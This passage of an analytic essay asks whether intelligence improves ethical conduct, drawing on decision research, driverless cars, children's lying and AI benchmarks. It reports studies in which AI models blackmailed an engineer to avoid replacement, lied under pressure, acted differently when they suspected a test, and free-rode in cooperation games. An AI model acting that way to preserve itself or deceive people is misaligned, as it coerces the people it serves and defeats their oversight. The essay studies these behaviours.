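The criteria for the two scores also overlap. Judges gave a forecast credit for covering the people affected and their goals, and gave a decision credit for regard for those people's welfare, so a student who kept them in mind would score well on both. The same panel judged both answers, so a judge who admired a student's forecast may have been generous to the decision that followed. Stenmark accepts that using the same panel may have strengthened the association.

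In *Looking around and looking ahead*, Fichtel, Gujar and colleagues (2022) tested whether forecasting causes better decisions by telling participants to forecast either many or few outcomes before making a plan. They also varied how serious the consequences were and how far people agreed about the ethical issue. They concluded that agreement about the issue may not help people decide ethically if the consequences are minor or if people do not forecast extensively. They did not report a simple gain from forecasting more.

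Stenmark and colleagues did not report how many possible actions their students listed, though that number would be the most useful one for testing the argument that foresight removes dilemmas. The judges counted consequences, not actions, so a student could get a high score by thinking carefully about two obvious choices without finding a third.

### Organisations that consider one option

Paul Nutt, a professor of management at Ohio State University, spent decades studying how organisations make decisions, including how many alternatives they considered. In *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), he examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada and concluded that half had failed. He blamed managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to push the plan through. In *Why Decisions Fail* (Nutt, 2002), he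 expanded the set to 400 decisions and estimated that two-thirds used tactics that were questionable or likely to fail.

Most of these organisations considered only whether to go ahead with their plan. According to the blog post *How to make better decisions*, leaders considered exactly one alternative in 70 per cent of important strategic decisions. Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, who seek a mathematical explanation for Nutt's results, report that companies considered only one alternative in the vast majority of cases, and that about half of those decisions failed.

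Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive* (2013) compares outcomes in a sample of 168 decisions that Nutt had analysed. Decisions about whether to adopt a single plan failed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for decisions with two or more alternatives. *How to make better decisions* describes a larger difference at a technology firm, where leaders looked back at decisions from ten years earlier. The share that had turned out really well was six times higher when the team had considered two alternatives. But people may remember the process behind a success as more careful than it was.

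A gap between 52 and 32 per cent could appear even if considering a second option prevented no failures. Suppose that decisions a boss imposes fail 60 per cent of the time and all others fail 30 per cent of the time, however many options anyone considered. If bosses impose three-quarters of the single-option decisions and one in twenty of the decisions with more options, the failure rates will be about 52 and 32 per cent. In that case, asking bosses to write down a second option before they impose the first would not reduce failures.

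Nutt's other findings give this worry some support. According to an Ohio State University news release about his research, edicts were the least successful of the four tactics he compared, yet managers used them in nearly 40 per cent of decisions. The most successful tactic worked about 90 per cent of the time, but managers used it in only about 8 per cent of cases. A manager who asks for alternatives may also be consulting the people who will have to carry out the plan, and they may cooperate because she asked them.

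An experiment can separate these influences. In 2010 the computer scientist Steven Dow and colleagues asked 33 people to design a web advertisement and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group made several designs before getting feedback on them together, while the other got feedback on each design before starting the next. Both groups made the same number of designs, but the first group's final advertisements attracted more clicks. This is better evidence that comparing alternatives side by side can improve a result, although few moral decisions resemble designing an advertisement.

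Nutt wasn't measuring ethics either. In the research the university described, a decision failed if the organisation never put it to use, as happened with 37 per cent of them. If a company carefully compared three ways of hiding a defect from its customers and adopted the best one, that decision would count as a success. His work suggests that managers often stop looking for options early, and gives some reason to think that this harms their own plans.

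### How a driverless car avoids choosing a victim

Driverless cars offer a way to test the argument from foresight under conditions that engineers can measure. Philosophers and psychologists have often asked whom such a car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, participants made 84 decisions about such dilemmas, some with less than five seconds for each and others with up to a minute. The extra time let them think harder about who should be hurt, but they had no option to slow the car before the dilemma arose.

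A real car can slow down earlier. At speed *v*, it travels a distance *vt* before the brakes take effect, where *t* is the delay, and another *v*²/2*a* while braking, where *a* is its deceleration. Its total stopping distance is therefore *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead on a dry road, where a car can brake at about 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
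|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 second | 27.7 m | Hits the child at 37 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.3 seconds | 17.9 m | Stops |
| 40 km/h | 1 second | 19.9 m | Just stops |
| 30 km/h | 1 second | 13.3 m | Stops with room to spare |

The driver in the first row may feel forced to choose between hitting the child and swerving into somebody else. But the car would stop in time if the driver reacted faster, drove more slowly or noticed the child 8 metres earlier. Stopping is an acceptable option that doesn't require anyone to decide whose life matters more.

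The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that trolley problems are a poor guide to the ethics of self-driving cars. One of his objections is that their assumptions fit together badly, because the car has too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose its victim. He also thinks that people who disagree about morality but share the roads need a political decision about how cars should behave, which a philosopher's verdict on a thought experiment cannot provide.

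The example with the child supports his first objection at city speeds. If the driver in the first row swerved instead of braking, the car, with the same grip, would move only about 0.7 metres sideways before it reached the child. A computer that reacted in 0.3 seconds could swerve much further, but it could also stop. The objection is weaker on a motorway. At 100 km/h, not counting the distance covered during the reaction time, a car needs about 55 metres to stop but only about 21 metres to move two metres sideways. If an obstacle is between those distances away, the driver or computer can choose what the car hits but cannot stop in time, unless the car had slowed down earlier.

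### Risk in ordinary driving

Himmelreich would rather discuss ordinary situations, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. These matter because they happen constantly and thousands of cars may run the same software. They also involve conflicts between safety and other aims. A car that drove at 30 km/h instead of 50 would take 20 minutes rather than 12 to cover 10 kilometres, and passengers who found this too slow might go back to driving themselves.

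In 2019, the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan replied to critics of trolley problems that a similar conflict is hidden in everyday driving. If a car between a truck and a cyclist moves away from the truck, its passenger becomes slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Probably nobody will be hurt on that trip, but over billions of trips the car's usual position affects how many passengers and how many cyclists die.

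Foresight helps here too, because the car can wait behind the cyclist until the truck has gone. But somebody has to decide how long the passenger should wait to spare the cyclist a very small risk, and no distance eliminates every risk. Seeing further ahead replaces a rare choice about whom to hit with a frequent choice about how much risk each person should bear. This is usually much better for the people on the road, but it doesn't settle how to divide the risk fairly.

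The crash records of driverless cars are encouraging. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Crashes of the second kind were so rare that the plausible range for the reduction was 39 to 99 per cent.

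The researchers work for the company, and it is impossible to tell from crash figures how much of the improvement comes from better prediction. The cars also never drink, text or fall asleep, and an unintelligent machine that always obeyed the speed limit would share some of these advantages.

Individual crashes show more clearly what foresight requires. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 70 km/h. It had roughly 110 metres to stop and needed less than 50, so nobody had to choose between victims. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was not watching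 the road.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a large parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Federal regulators began investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. The quick reaction made the accident less severe, but a car that had predicted that children might be behind parked cars could have approached more slowly.

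### An AI model with few options

The AI company Anthropic ran a test in which it deliberately removed options. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes the scenario. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it. Other emails revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model's instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

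The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. According to the system card, Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as sending pleas to the decision-makers.

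This is some evidence that a wider set of options improves conduct, because being able to send a plea gave the model a way to try to avoid replacement without threatening anybody. However, the system card gives no percentage for the less restricted versions to compare with the 84 per cent, so it is unclear how much the extra options helped. It is also unclear what the model would have done if everyone had ignored its pleas.

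The restricted version was not a moral dilemma, because the model could accept replacement without harming anybody. It usually rejected that option. More foresight would not have helped, since the model already predicted well enough that a threat might work, and its instructions had encouraged it to think about the long term. Its desire to behave well was too weak when this conflicted with its other aims. Hume would expect the argument from foresight to fail at this step.

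In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger set of experiments with 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. This makes moral ignorance a less likely explanation for the blackmail, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

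Critics objected that the setting was contrived, and Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this. Real workplaces usually offer more than two choices. The emails also placed the affair close to the news of the replacement, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might have inferred that it was supposed to use the secret. Some models may have treated the scenario as a story. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that it blackmailed because it thought nothing was at stake, although what it said may not match what drove its behaviour.

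Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. The company credited changes in training. The models still had few options, so the improvement cannot have come from giving them more. Part of it might have come from models recognising the test, which newspapers and research papers had by then described in detail. A model may behave better when it recognises a test.

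### Separating foresight, options and intelligence

The evidence that good forecasts make people more ethical is suggestive at best. It comes from students' written answers to imaginary problems, and when Fichtel and colleagues changed how much people forecast, they found no straightforward benefit. The evidence is stronger that people can improve their foresight without becoming more intelligent. In the tournament that Tetlock and his co-authors analysed, forecasters who were trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams that shared information also tended to be more accurate.

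The case that having more options helps is stronger, but it depends on what the agent wants. A car that can stop in time doesn't have to choose whom to hit, and the laws of motion leave little doubt that stopping is the reason. This works because the car's designers wanted it to stop. Nutt's managers benefited from a second option only if they were willing to adopt it, and Claude Opus 4 usually didn't take the acceptable option it already had.

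None of this evidence isolates the effect of intelligence. Neither the Oklahoma experiments nor Nutt's comparisons adjusted for it, and Claude Opus 4 differs from later models in its training as well as its capability. On the roads, drivers of any ability can get much of the benefit of planners' foresight by slowing down. In 2009 Chris Grundy and colleagues estimated that 20 mph zones, most of them with speed humps or similar measures, had reduced road casualties in the affected parts of London by about 42 per cent.

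## How the same abilities serve deception and self-justification

A system that can find more options will find harmful ones as well as acceptable ones. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 could threaten the engineer only because it was able to connect two facts in the emails, his affair and his part in replacing the model.

Suppose a landlord who wants more income from a house can only think to repaint it and charge £1,000 a year more. A cleverer landlord also thinks of letting the attic, which would bring in £4,000, and of cutting off the heating until an elderly tenant on a low rent leaves, which would bring in £7,000. If she rules out cruelty, she lets the attic, and her cleverness benefits both her and the new lodger, but if she cares only about money, she cuts off the old tenant's heating. The less clever landlord might care just as little about his tenants and still do them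 no harm, because he never thought of cutting off the heating.

An extra option cannot leave an agent worse off by its own standard as long as the agent chooses well and nobody else reacts to the option, but it can leave other people much worse off if that standard ignores them.

### Lying and other people's beliefs

Lying means trying to make somebody believe something you think is false. A small child who assumes everybody knows what she knows has no reason to try. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people want, know and believe. They often test it with a story in which a girl puts a toy in one place and leaves, and somebody moves it while she is away. Most three-year-olds expect her to look where the toy is now, but by four or five, most children realise she will look where she left it.

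Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, tested whether teaching honest children to understand others' thoughts makes them deceptive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the method. Each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter had her eyes closed. She then asked where it was and chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the sweet only by lying. The researchers selected 42 children of about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds, even though they lost the sweet each time.

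The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of training, each lasting six sessions. One group learned about beliefs. For example, a child opened a pencil box, found something else inside, and had to say what another person would expect to find there. The control group practised reasoning about quantities. Afterwards the first group lied in about six rounds out of ten and the control group in fewer than two, according to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month.

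The children were assigned to their training at random, so the lessons about beliefs probably caused the lying. Younger children repeatedly fail to lie in a similar game. Lombrozo attributes this at least partly to their not realising that another person's beliefs can differ from reality, rather than to a strong wish to be good. The experiment shows that understanding beliefs gives children the means to deceive. It doesn't show whether the training made them less honest in general, because misleading an opponent in a hiding game is closer to bluffing at cards than to betraying a friend. Researchers would have had to check whether the children also began lying to their parents.

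Most other studies have measured children's theory of mind and lying without training the children, and have found a weak link. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23, so theory of mind accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in lying. Another 2021 review found a correlation of 0.17.

Most of those studies tested children only once, so it is hard to tell whether understanding beliefs leads to lying or practice at lying teaches children about beliefs. For *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) therefore tested 104 Chinese children three times, four months apart, with a similar hiding game. Children who understood false beliefs better at one test lied more at the next, even after the researchers allowed for age,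 family background, verbal ability and self-control. Earlier lying did not predict later understanding. Wang and colleagues cite two other studies that followed children over time and had different results. One found no link between the ages of four and six. In the other, understanding other people's desires predicted lying, but understanding false beliefs did not.

The same data contain a result more relevant to intelligence in general. Verbal ability, which Wang and colleagues measured by asking children to retell a story, had correlations with lying of only 0.04, 0.06 and 0.13 at the three tests, all small enough to be due to chance. The same may be true of adults. In 2012 the psychologist Gordon Wright and colleagues had people try to deceive one another face to face. Good liars were also good at spotting lies, but neither skill was related to intelligence scores.

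So a high IQ may do little to make a person a better liar. This is less reassuring about machines, because writers on AI usually count skill at prediction as intelligence, and that skill includes predicting what people will believe.

### Lies told out of kindness

Understanding other minds also helps children be kind. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which an adult showed that they liked broccoli more than crackers and then asked for food. At 18 months, but not at 14 months, children handed over the broccoli, although they presumably preferred the crackers themselves. Wang and colleagues cite reviews in which children with a better theory of mind were more helpful, more popular and less aggressive.

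The link with lying extends even to lies told out of kindness. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a rubbish bag or a piece of crumpled paper, and the woman who had supposedly chosen it asked whether they liked it. The researchers then randomly assigned 66 children who had told her the truth to four weekly lessons, either on what the characters in stories were thinking or on physical events in stories.

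Two weeks after the lessons, the children received another bad present. They got one point for claiming to like it and another for giving a plausible reason. Those who had studied the characters' thoughts averaged 0.81 points, and the control group averaged 0.21. After six months the difference had disappeared.

The lessons may have taught children how to change other people's minds as well as understand them. In one of the stories, a girl gets a turn on a swing by telling her friend that the friend's mother wants her at home. The class also discussed what a character could say to change somebody else's mind. A child could learn from this how to spare a person's feelings or how to get the swing, but Gao and colleagues tested only the first.

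### Reasoning towards a welcome conclusion

People can also mislead themselves through motivated reasoning, when wanting a conclusion affects how they seek or weigh evidence. Benjamin Franklin describes an example in his autobiography. As a young man he had given up eating animals and considered catching fish a kind of unprovoked murder. Then, on a voyage from Boston, other passengers fried fresh cod, which he had once loved. He remembered seeing small fish in the stomachs of larger ones, decided that if fish ate each other he could eat them, and ate heartily. He later joked that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for whatever one wants to do.

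A better reasoner might be better at finding such excuses. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this idea by giving 1,111 American adults a problem that is easy to get wrong. Some saw these invented results from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

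The rash improved in 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream and in 84 per cent of those who did not, so the cream did harm. At first glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. Most participants got the answer wrong, but those with better numeracy (skill with numbers) got it right more often.

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some of them, so that the correct answer was sometimes that crime had fallen and sometimes that it had risen. Participants got the answer right more often when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate.

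Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. They accept a first impression if it suits their politics, and otherwise work out the percentages and discover that it was wrong. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre object that this isn't motivated reasoning, because politics may affect whether somebody bothers to calculate without distorting the calculation itself.

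Checking a surprising result more carefully than an expected one can also be sensible. A chemist whose thermometer shows water boiling at 60 degrees should suspect the thermometer. But people who check only unwelcome results end up with a one-sided picture, even if each check is honest. A company director who investigates complaints against her rivals, but never those against herself, could sincerely believe she has the cleaner record.

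### Whether intelligence reduces or increases the bias

The claim that numeracy makes political bias worse has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with a sample large enough to detect the effect and an analysis plan fixed in advance, but did not find that polarisation increases with numeracy. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro and colleagues also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. In a 2018 experiment by Thérèse Lind and colleagues, Swedes judged similar figures about refugees and crime, and the more numerate participants were less biased.

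People tend to favour their own side when judging evidence, which psychologists call myside bias. In experiments published in 2008, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the same was true of an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on their university admissions tests were just as biased as the rest. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

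Yet intelligent people do seem able to set their opinions aside when asked. In a 1997 study, Stanovich and West told students to judge the quality of arguments regardless of whether they agreed with the conclusions, and the more able students did this better. But people may not use this ability unless they have a reason to.

Intelligence may make a biased person more persuasive. In research David Perkins and colleagues published in 1991, people with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side of a public question, but not more arguments for the other side.

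The evidence suggests that intelligence gives little protection against self-serving reasoning, but it does not establish that intelligence makes it worse. Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions about public questions. A person deciding whether her own tax return is honest has more to gain from the answer, but she also knows facts that nobody can dispute.

### How fewer wrongdoers can do more harm

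Even if intelligence improves conduct on average, it may also make each remaining wrongdoer more effective. Suppose a town becomes more capable and half of its wrongdoers reform, but everyone now has four times as much effect on other people, for good or ill.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who do harm | 100 | 50 |
| Harm done by each | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| Total harm | £100,000 | £200,000 |
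| People who do good | 900 | 950 |
| Good done by each | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| Total good | £900,000 | £3,800,000 |

Total harm doubles even though the average person has become more decent. In general, if each wrongdoer does *k* times as much damage, total harm rises unless the number of wrongdoers falls to 1/*k* of its previous level or lower. In Finland, men in the lowest third of the intelligence scale were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the top third. That advantage would disappear if the average felony by a man in the top third did 3.6 times as much damage as one by a man in the lowest third.

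The damage from a single crime can vary far more than that. When the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008, his customers had lost about $17.5 billion they had invested, although a trustee later recovered most of it. By comparison, all the burglars in the United States together took about $3 billion worth of property in 2019. Madoff's crime depended on his position and reputation as well as his ability, but ability can help a person gain both.

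The best reply to this argument is also in the table. The town gains far more than it loses, because competence multiplies good conduct too. The chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made from it now helps feed nearly half the world. He also directed the German army's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915. Few people would wish that nobody had discovered his process. Greater competence also helps the police, doctors and engineers who prevent harm or repair it.

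The reply is weaker when harm is irreversible, because good conduct elsewhere cannot make up for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose that 1,000 people each have the power to cause one, and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is 63 per cent. If everyone becomes half as likely to want to, the chance is still 39 per cent.

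Copies of a single AI would not be independent in this way. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the original has a catastrophic goal, the chance that any of its 1,000 copies has one is also 1 in 1,000. But if one copy has it, they all do, and there would be no well-meaning copy to stop the others.

### Machines that know their own motives

One of Hall's two reasons to expect AIs to be more honest than people is that they could understand their own motives better. Human faces and voices tend to give liars away, so the safest way to tell a lie is to believe it, and he thinks people have become very good at this. An AI that could examine its own workings might have no illusions about why it acts.

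But a system can contain all the facts about itself without being able to report them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Later that year, Anthropic researchers planted the internal pattern for a concept in newer models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, identified the concept about a fifth of the time. The more capable models tended to do better, which is some support for Hall's expectation, but the ability was unreliable.

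Accurate self-knowledge would also not prevent an AI from deliberately lying about what it wants. If people deceive themselves because their faces can reveal their lies, an AI that communicates in text has less need to, since its readers can't see a face.

Hall's other reason is that AIs could give guarantees that others can check. He illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a glass box containing a thousand. Once the money is in place, taking both boxes always yields a thousand more. But a player benefits from being unable to take the glass box, because the predictor will then almost certainly have filled the closed one. Hall thinks strong emotions commit people in a similar way. Revenge may not be worth the trouble after a robbery, but robbers avoid anyone they know will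 seek it regardless. An AI could give such a guarantee by showing others its program.

Such guarantees could make even a single trade honest. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose Anna submits one that sends cloth if Ben's program is word for word the same as hers, and rags otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, each earns 3. If he submits anything else, he receives rags and earns at most 1. This arrangement doesn't require either merchant to be patient or kind.

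Ben must understand the program, know that it is the one Anna will run, and be sure that she cannot change it after he has committed himself. Hall thinks that a self-improving AI would keep its ability to give guarantees because being trustworthy is valuable, but this holds only while the AI still needs other people's trust. He also admits that AIs might enter an arms race between deceiving and detecting deception, as humans did, but hopes that groups of honest AIs would prosper enough to win it.

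Even a perfect guarantee ensures only that an agent will do what it has committed to do, which may be harmful. A commitment to revenge, for example, works as a threat. Blackmailers often have to bluff, because carrying out the threat gains them nothing and may expose them. A blackmailer who could prove that he would publish compromising photographs, whatever the consequences for himself, would be much harder to refuse.

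## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Researchers can test the link between intelligence and conduct more directly in AI models than in people, because they can put the same questions to dozens of models and repeat them as often as they like. Most of the evidence concerns large language models. Researchers usually estimate a model's capability (how well it performs tasks, whatever their purpose) from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some use rougher measures, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it.

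More capable models generally know more about ethics, but the evidence on whether they behave better is mixed. Much of it is hard to interpret because developers also tend to give newer models more safety training.

### What models know about ethics

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether tests meant to measure an AI model's safety actually measure its capability. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety test, which is how closely the two rankings of the models agree. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model.

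| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

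The first two correlations are about as high as the one between the maths sections of the two main American college admissions tests. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

More capable models did worse on the last two tests, which measure conduct. The MACHIAVELLI result deserves less weight because scores varied little between models. Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among the arguments people give for not working on machine ethics. Their results support this claim for moral knowledge but not for either kind of conduct.

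Tests like ETHICS have an answer key. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, instead recorded what people prefer in cases where they disagree. Participants around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed the chance of being spared. When humans chose, for example, being young instead of elderly raised that chance by about 50 percentage points, or 0.5. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the average human. The distance between a model and humans is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

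Larger models were closer to humans. Their distance from humans was roughly proportional to *S*⁻⁰·¹, where *S* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

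In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models. Among those whose size was public, larger models tended to be closer to human moral judgments, with a moderate correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer models were not reliably closer. The distance of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was further from humans than most versions of the older GPT-4.

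Being close to the average human is also not the same as judging well. Participants in the Moral Machine preferred to save people who were young, female, fit or of high status. Suppose a model agreed with them about everything else but gave no weight to any of these four features, which many people would consider fairer. Using the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report (0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), its distance would be

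√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62.

The closest of the 52 models had a distance of about 0.6 from human preferences. By this measure, a model could move closer to humans by learning to value a rich man's life more than a poor man's. The participants were mostly from Western countries. These studies show that larger models reproduce common moral preferences more accurately, but an agent could use knowledge of those preferences to manipulate people as well as to please them.

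### Whether more capable models are more honest

A model that gives more correct answers can look more honest even if it has only learned more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

Researchers wrote 1,500 prompts that gave a model an incentive to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral ways, and if its answers agreed, they treated them as its belief. They counted the model as accurate if its belief was true, and as lying if it contradicted its belief under pressure.

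Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Lying was common. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent.

The negative correlation does not prove that more capable models were more willing to lie. The researchers counted a model as lying only when it contradicted a settled belief, so a model with fewer settled beliefs had fewer chances to lie. Suppose a small model has a settled belief on 50 per cent of the questions and lies on 40 per cent of those, or 20 per cent of all questions. A larger model has a settled belief on 90 per cent and lies on 30 per cent of those, or 27 per cent of all questions. The larger model gets a worse honesty score even though it lies less often when it has a belief to contradict.

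Differences between companies may also have affected the result. At three of the companies, the newer or more advanced model lied somewhat less: Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 less than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4.5 very slightly less than GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues infer from the overall pattern that high honesty scores probably come from developers' design decisions and later training, not from capability alone.

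Some of the lies were also a form of obedience. In part of the test, the model deceived the user directly, but elsewhere it wrote material that the user could use to deceive someone else. A model that writes a false press statement because its user wants one is more like a compliant employee than a dishonest one. The public may not care about the difference, but a developer who wants to correct the behaviour needs to know whether the problem is dishonesty or compliance.

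A trend among existing models can reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they had picked up more of the misconceptions in their training text, but still larger models later did better.

### Whether models that reason more cooperate more

Public goods games test whether a player will give something up to benefit a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them in a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, while the other three players get 50 each. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes, compared with 100 if nobody does.

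Li and Shirado ran one round of the game 100 times with each of several models. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Times it contributed | Reasoning model | Times it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
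| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

Reasoning reduced contributions in every pair, but by very different amounts. The small drop for Claude suggests that whether reasoning makes a model selfish depends partly on how the company trains it.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason by having it break the decision into steps. With fifteen steps, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model following that step may behave selfishly because of the instruction, rather than because it has reasoned more.

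Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions. Unlike the clever students in Proto and colleagues' experiment, groups of o1 did not learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. One possible reason is that Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, whereas a student who expects to meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate.

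A more complex game gave a less clear result. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. It also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each copy earned 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

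Copies of the ordinary model Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. Copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. With OpenAI's o3-mini, however, the same model could be compared at different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting of o3-mini | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
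|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

More reasoning went with larger average contributions, but the highest reasoning setting also had far more free-riding. Earnings fell below the 40 tokens that complete selfishness would have produced, which can happen because each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the victim. Someone could use this table to argue that reasoning helps cooperation or harms it, depending on which column they cite.

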